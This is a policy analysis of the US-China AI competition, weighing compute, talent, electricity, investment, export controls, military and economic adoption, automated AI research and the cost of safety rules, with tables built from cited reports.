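RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year and argued that this would matter little. A country with few chips can still train one good model, but the shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier and how many people can use the results. RAND compared AI systems to remote employees and concluded that a country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many. Its chart gives the United States 77% of compute and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4. Chinese models did not catch up in 2025, but the argument does not depend on that forecast.

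CSIS measures the competition mainly by computing power but doubts that national totals decide it. China can keep up if one laboratory has enough chips in one place, and CSIS thought China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, as large as those used for the biggest American training runs at the time. CSIS expects concentrating chips in this way to fail in a longer race, because a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030.

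In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) says compute is likely to be decisive and calls it China's principal chokepoint, though he grants that China has world-class engineers and enormous energy resources.

Anthropic goes furthest, arguing that talent, data and better algorithms are irrelevant without enough compute. A lead in compute also becomes a lead in algorithms, because more chips allow more experiments. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation.

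Anthropic would profit from these policies, because it competes with Chinese developers for customers and chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a wider pattern in which technology companies cite the race with China to argue for policies that suit them, from export controls to lighter regulation. Nvidia, which would profit from selling chips to China, has argued for the opposite policy. Feith and Anthropic agree, but this adds little evidence because both appear to rely on the Council on Foreign Relations' comparison of Huawei and Nvidia.

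### Talent, methods and the power to withhold chips

Talent is probably less equal than the argument assumes. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and more and more of them stay there to work. But many others work in America. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study in which 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries.

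Qian says the chip shortage is one reason researchers prefer American laboratories, because it leaves them less freedom to try new ideas in China. A Shanghai investor told the Hindustan Times that China's top engineers might leave the country if they cannot get chips. America's lead in talent therefore comes partly from its lead in computing power. It also comes from high pay and immigration policy, and a government can change immigration policy much faster than it can build a chip industry.

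The two countries are closer to equal in methods, because laboratories in both publish and copy them. China's supposed advantage in data also looks small, because raw text matters mostly in pre-training, the first stage of making a model. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026.

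Computing power is easier for a government to withhold than talent or methods, because only a few companies make the best chips. But the United States needs its allies' help. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that Taiwan leads in making advanced processors, the Netherlands in the machines that print them, and South Korea in memory. Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell China the tools it needs to expand its own chipmaking.

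If the United States withholds chips, it also has to consider what China might withhold in return. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an August report from Rhodium Group, compare China with a "G7+" bloc that includes the G7 countries, the European Union, South Korea and Taiwan. They judge the bloc dominant in chips and cloud computing and level with China in AI models, while China leads in energy and dominates critical raw materials. In 2025 Beijing restricted exports of critical minerals. Feith reports that Washington then shelved a rule extending its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

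### Electricity

China generated 10,707 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, more than twice America's 4,670, according to JPMorganChase. Chan (2026) testified to the House Select Committee on China that the country added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, about 80% of it solar and wind. American developers often wait for permits and grid connections. Rhodium Group considers energy the main limit on new AI data centres everywhere except China.

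Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that electricity cannot make up for missing chips. One way to test this is to compare the chips each country could power with the chips it has. The table starts from JPMorganChase's figures for the growth in yearly electricity generation since 2019. It uses the power drawn by computing equipment, excluding cooling, at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia and OpenAI's in Texas. The Chinese chip count is IFP's estimate for 2026, excluding rented chips. The American count is 72% of the roughly 40 million H100e that chipmakers had probably sold worldwide by September 2026.

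| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in yearly generation since 2019 | 2,500 TWh | 221 TWh |
| The same growth as continuous power | 285 GW | 25 GW |
| Power per H100e | 2.1 kW | 1.2 kW |
| H100e that this growth could run | 136 million | 22 million |
| H100e in the country in 2026 | 3.5 million | about 30 million |

Data centres could never have all the new electricity, because factories, homes and vehicles use much of it. Even so, six years of growth in China's electricity supply could run nearly 40 times as many chips as the country has. In America, the growth could run only about three-quarters of the country's chips, and data centres have to take the rest of their power from existing supply. Qian is right that China currently lacks chips, while the United States is increasingly short of power.

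China does not lack data centre buildings either. JPMorganChase puts its total data centre capacity at 31.9 gigawatts, compared with 53.7 in the United States. The United States therefore has about 1.7 times as much data centre capacity as China, but about seven times as much AI computing power located there. The bank also repeats a March 2025 estimate that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle, and attributes this to the shortage of advanced servers.

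Cheap electricity makes up for the inefficiency of Huawei's chips but saves little money overall. At the average prices that JPMorganChase gives for late 2025, $0.08 per kilowatt-hour in China and $0.18 in America, a year's electricity costs about $1,500 per H100e in China and $1,800 in America. In Dallas, where the price is about $0.07, the American figure would fall to $700. These sums are small compared with the hardware, which costs more than $20,000 per H100e.

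A power shortage could still reduce the American lead by leaving chips idle. It would have to idle six of every seven American chips to remove a sevenfold lead. About four-fifths of the AI computing power sold worldwide was running at the end of 2025. American companies can also install chips in countries with spare power, as OpenAI and its partners plan to do in Abu Dhabi.

Electricity could matter much more by 2030. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm cited by JPMorganChase, expects China to add more than 3.4 terawatts of capacity by then, nearly six times as much as the United States. In a Gallup survey, seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. If Chinese factories learn to mass-produce chips, China will be able to power them immediately, while American companies may still be waiting for grid connections.

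### Money

American companies also have far more to spend. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five American hyperscalers would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related capital in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. JPMorganChase's figures for 2025, which cover a different set of companies, are $490 billion for the American companies and $98 billion for the Chinese ones.

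American companies' larger budgets may explain more of the gap in chips than export controls do. The New Carlisle data centre in Indiana cost about $50,000 per H100e, and Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia about $79,000. If each side spent its whole 2026 budget at its own cost per H100e, the American companies would get about 15 million H100e and the Chinese companies 1.3 million, so the American companies would have nearly 12 times as many. If the Chinese companies could build at the American cost, they would get 2 million, and the American companies would still have 7.5 times as many.

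But Chinese budgets also depend on what companies can buy. The high price of H200 servers on the mainland shows that some Chinese buyers could afford more chips than they can get. With free access to American chips, they would probably spend more. Even so, the United States added three to four times as much computing power as China in IFP's smallest export scenario for the B30A. A large part of the American lead would therefore probably survive without export controls, because it depends on money.

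A shortage of chips can leave Chinese start-ups short of money. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. According to the Hindustan Times, laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise funds. Tencent and Alibaba can survive a delay in releasing models because they have other businesses.

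America's advantage in money also depends on investors' confidence. JPMorganChase notes that AI investment exceeds AI revenue in both countries and that a growing share of the American boom depends on debt. If American spending halved and Chinese spending stayed the same, the ratio between them would fall from 7.5 to less than four. State support might protect China from a similar fall. Chan cites a new national venture capital fund of $138 billion, with robotics among its main targets.

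### Whether controls build up Chinese rivals

Jensen Huang and others argue that export controls will eventually destroy the American advantage by pushing China to build its own chip industry. Chan, who supports some controls, provides evidence for this. China has had plans for its chip industry for decades, but he thinks the first Trump administration's action to cut Huawei off from TSMC and the controls of 2022 and 2023 made self-sufficiency a priority for the whole state. Chinese laboratories also began working with Huawei and Cambricon to make their software run well on Chinese chips. Chan expects controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking later.

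Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, so it does not need controls to motivate it. Anthropic adds that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the restrictions. Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that China could buy American chips while developing its own.

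Beijing's decisions support the reply. After reports in September 2025 that Chinese regulators had banned purchases of Nvidia's RTX 6000D, Huang said he was disappointed and that Nvidia could serve a market only if the country wanted it to, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. In 2026 Beijing also held back most H200s. But it made these decisions after three years of controls, which may have taught it not to rely on American suppliers. The decisions are therefore good evidence that new sales would not end the drive for self-reliance, but they do little to show that controls never strengthened it.

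*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the law and economics institute ICLE, treats the dispute as mainly about timelines. Rhodium Group's December 2026 scenarios can be used to compare two policies by date: a deal that lets Chinese firms rent computing power from the large American cloud companies, and strict enforcement of the controls. The table gives the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all the computing power Chinese firms can use.

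| American policy | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese chipmaking | 2030, fast growth in Chinese chipmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal on rentals | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese chipmaking, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead than a deal does, whether Chinese chipmaking grows quickly or slowly. If Huang is completely right, strict enforcement leads to fast growth and a deal leads to slow growth. In that case, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, but strict enforcement gives a larger lead in 2027.

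The United States would have a fivefold lead in either case, but its lead would be more secure under the deal, because some of China's computing power would come from rented chips that Washington could cut off. Under strict enforcement, China would own nearly all of its chips and have an industry that could keep growing after 2030. On these figures, the self-reliance argument is weak if the race ends before 2030 but much stronger if it continues into the next decade.

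### Use across the economy and in war

Chan told the committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most mental work, mattered. But he thinks China is running several other races, to make models efficient, spread their use and build AI into machines. China's "AI+" plan aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% penetration of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Rhodium Group's August report calls these targets vague and hard to measure.

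JPMorganChase describes the Chinese approach as a bet that a model 90% as capable but much cheaper will win most customers. It points out that in earlier technological revolutions, including the Industrial Revolution, widespread use sometimes mattered as much as being first. Even Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

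RAND's comparison with remote employees is a good reply for office work. Every agent that writes code or handles customers' requests uses computing power in a data centre, so a country short of chips can run fewer of them, however eager its companies are. The reply is weaker for robots, cars and drones, which can run small models on their own processors. The number of these machines a country has depends mostly on its factories. According to Chan, the Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

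Goujon and colleagues draw a similar distinction, rating China dominant in connected devices, including drones and industrial robots, and the G7+ bloc dominant in digital applications and services. Qian also warns against treating Chinese policy targets as achievements. China may come to lead in putting AI into physical products, but there is little sign yet that it is winning in software.

Military use probably takes only a small part of China's chips. ChinaTalk allotted 45,000 H100e to surveillance, military and industrial systems, less than 2% of the chips it thought China had. Even five times as many would be under a tenth of the total. The Chinese government can therefore find enough chips to run an existing model for its armed forces, even if companies have to wait. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

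A lead in computing power matters more in war if it lets a country develop new capabilities first. Anthropic gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to help fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. If China gets a similar model about seven months later, the United States has that long to repair its own systems and could also use the model for attacks. But in drone warfare, where the models can be small and the drones numerous, China's factories may be a bigger advantage than America's chips.

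### How AI-run research could change the value of a lead

In its December analysis, Rhodium Group says the basic question is whether AI systems that build their own successors would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have a more gradual effect. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect a decisive lead, while Huang sees such systems as another step in normal progress. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much that automation would speed up improvements in AI capabilities.

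Faster research does not automatically make a lead grow. Suppose American laboratories keep a 16-fold lead in chips, hardware grows fivefold a year on both sides, and American algorithms become 2.6 times as efficient each year. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, American research is four times as fast as Chinese research. The table shows the American lead after a year if Chinese laboratories learn every American method immediately, and if they learn none. In the last column, AI does enough of the research to triple the pace of algorithmic progress on both sides.

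| | Today's pace | Algorithms improve three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| American growth in effective compute | 13-fold a year | 88-fold a year |
| Lead at the start | 13 months | 7 months |
| Lead after a year, all methods shared | 13 months | 7 months |
| Lead after a year, no methods shared | 16 months | 13 months |

The starting lead is shorter in the last column because American laboratories would make in seven months the progress that now takes them 13, so each month of lead would represent more progress. If no methods spread, the American advantage in effective compute would grow from 16-fold to 137-fold in a year, compared with 33-fold at today's pace.

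The calculation leaves out distillation and assumes the square-root rule, but it shows that Anthropic's claim about a growing lead depends heavily on methods staying secret. Methods have spread quickly between laboratories so far, which supports the rows where the lead stays the same. The gap would grow faster than the table shows if AI researchers worked well only with the best models and Chinese laboratories could not use those models.

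The value of America's lead in chips also depends on when automated research arrives. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, Chinese factories will have had little time to expand, and strict export controls would matter most. But CSIS's point about concentration suggests the lead could matter less in a short race, because China may need only enough chips for one strong laboratory. In a slower race, a mix of smuggled and domestic chips would become less adequate as training runs grow, but China would also have time to build a chip industry.

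Alexander thinks China has planned for a slower race. In his account, it expects to take ten years to catch up in chips and accepts models one to two years behind while it puts AI into factories, robots and weapons. This plan makes sense if AI improves gradually. But if automated research gives the first country to achieve it a decisive lead, being one or two years behind could be disastrous for China.

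### What safety rules would cost

Alexander estimates that safety rules would reduce America's lead only slightly, though opponents of AI regulation often argue that they would end it. He expects the rules under discussion in late 2025, which mostly require companies to test their models and disclose the results, to add about 1% to the cost of training. He starts from $25 million for tests of a model that costs $25–75 billion to train, or about a thousandth. He multiplies this by ten because people at AI laboratories told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay. Further rules might add another 1%. A company that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best could then train one about 9.8 times larger.

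Effective compute is growing 13-fold a year, so losing 2% of it would set a laboratory back about three days. Alexander considers it possible that his estimate of the first 1% is ten times too low, in which case a 10% loss would set the laboratory back about two weeks. He contrasts these delays with IFP's finding that large chip sales could cut the American advantage in computing power from between 10- and 30-fold to about twofold.

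His estimate does not cover rules that stop training or delay a release, which slow a company down no matter how many chips it has. ChinaTalk argues that a delayed release could set American developers back less than it seems. If American companies kept new models private for six more months, Chinese developers would also wait about six months longer to learn from them. This holds only if the companies can keep the models secret and Chinese progress depends on American models as much as ChinaTalk thinks.

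Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. Some people in Washington want a larger lead for this reason, but none of those Qian asked could say clearly how large it would have to be.
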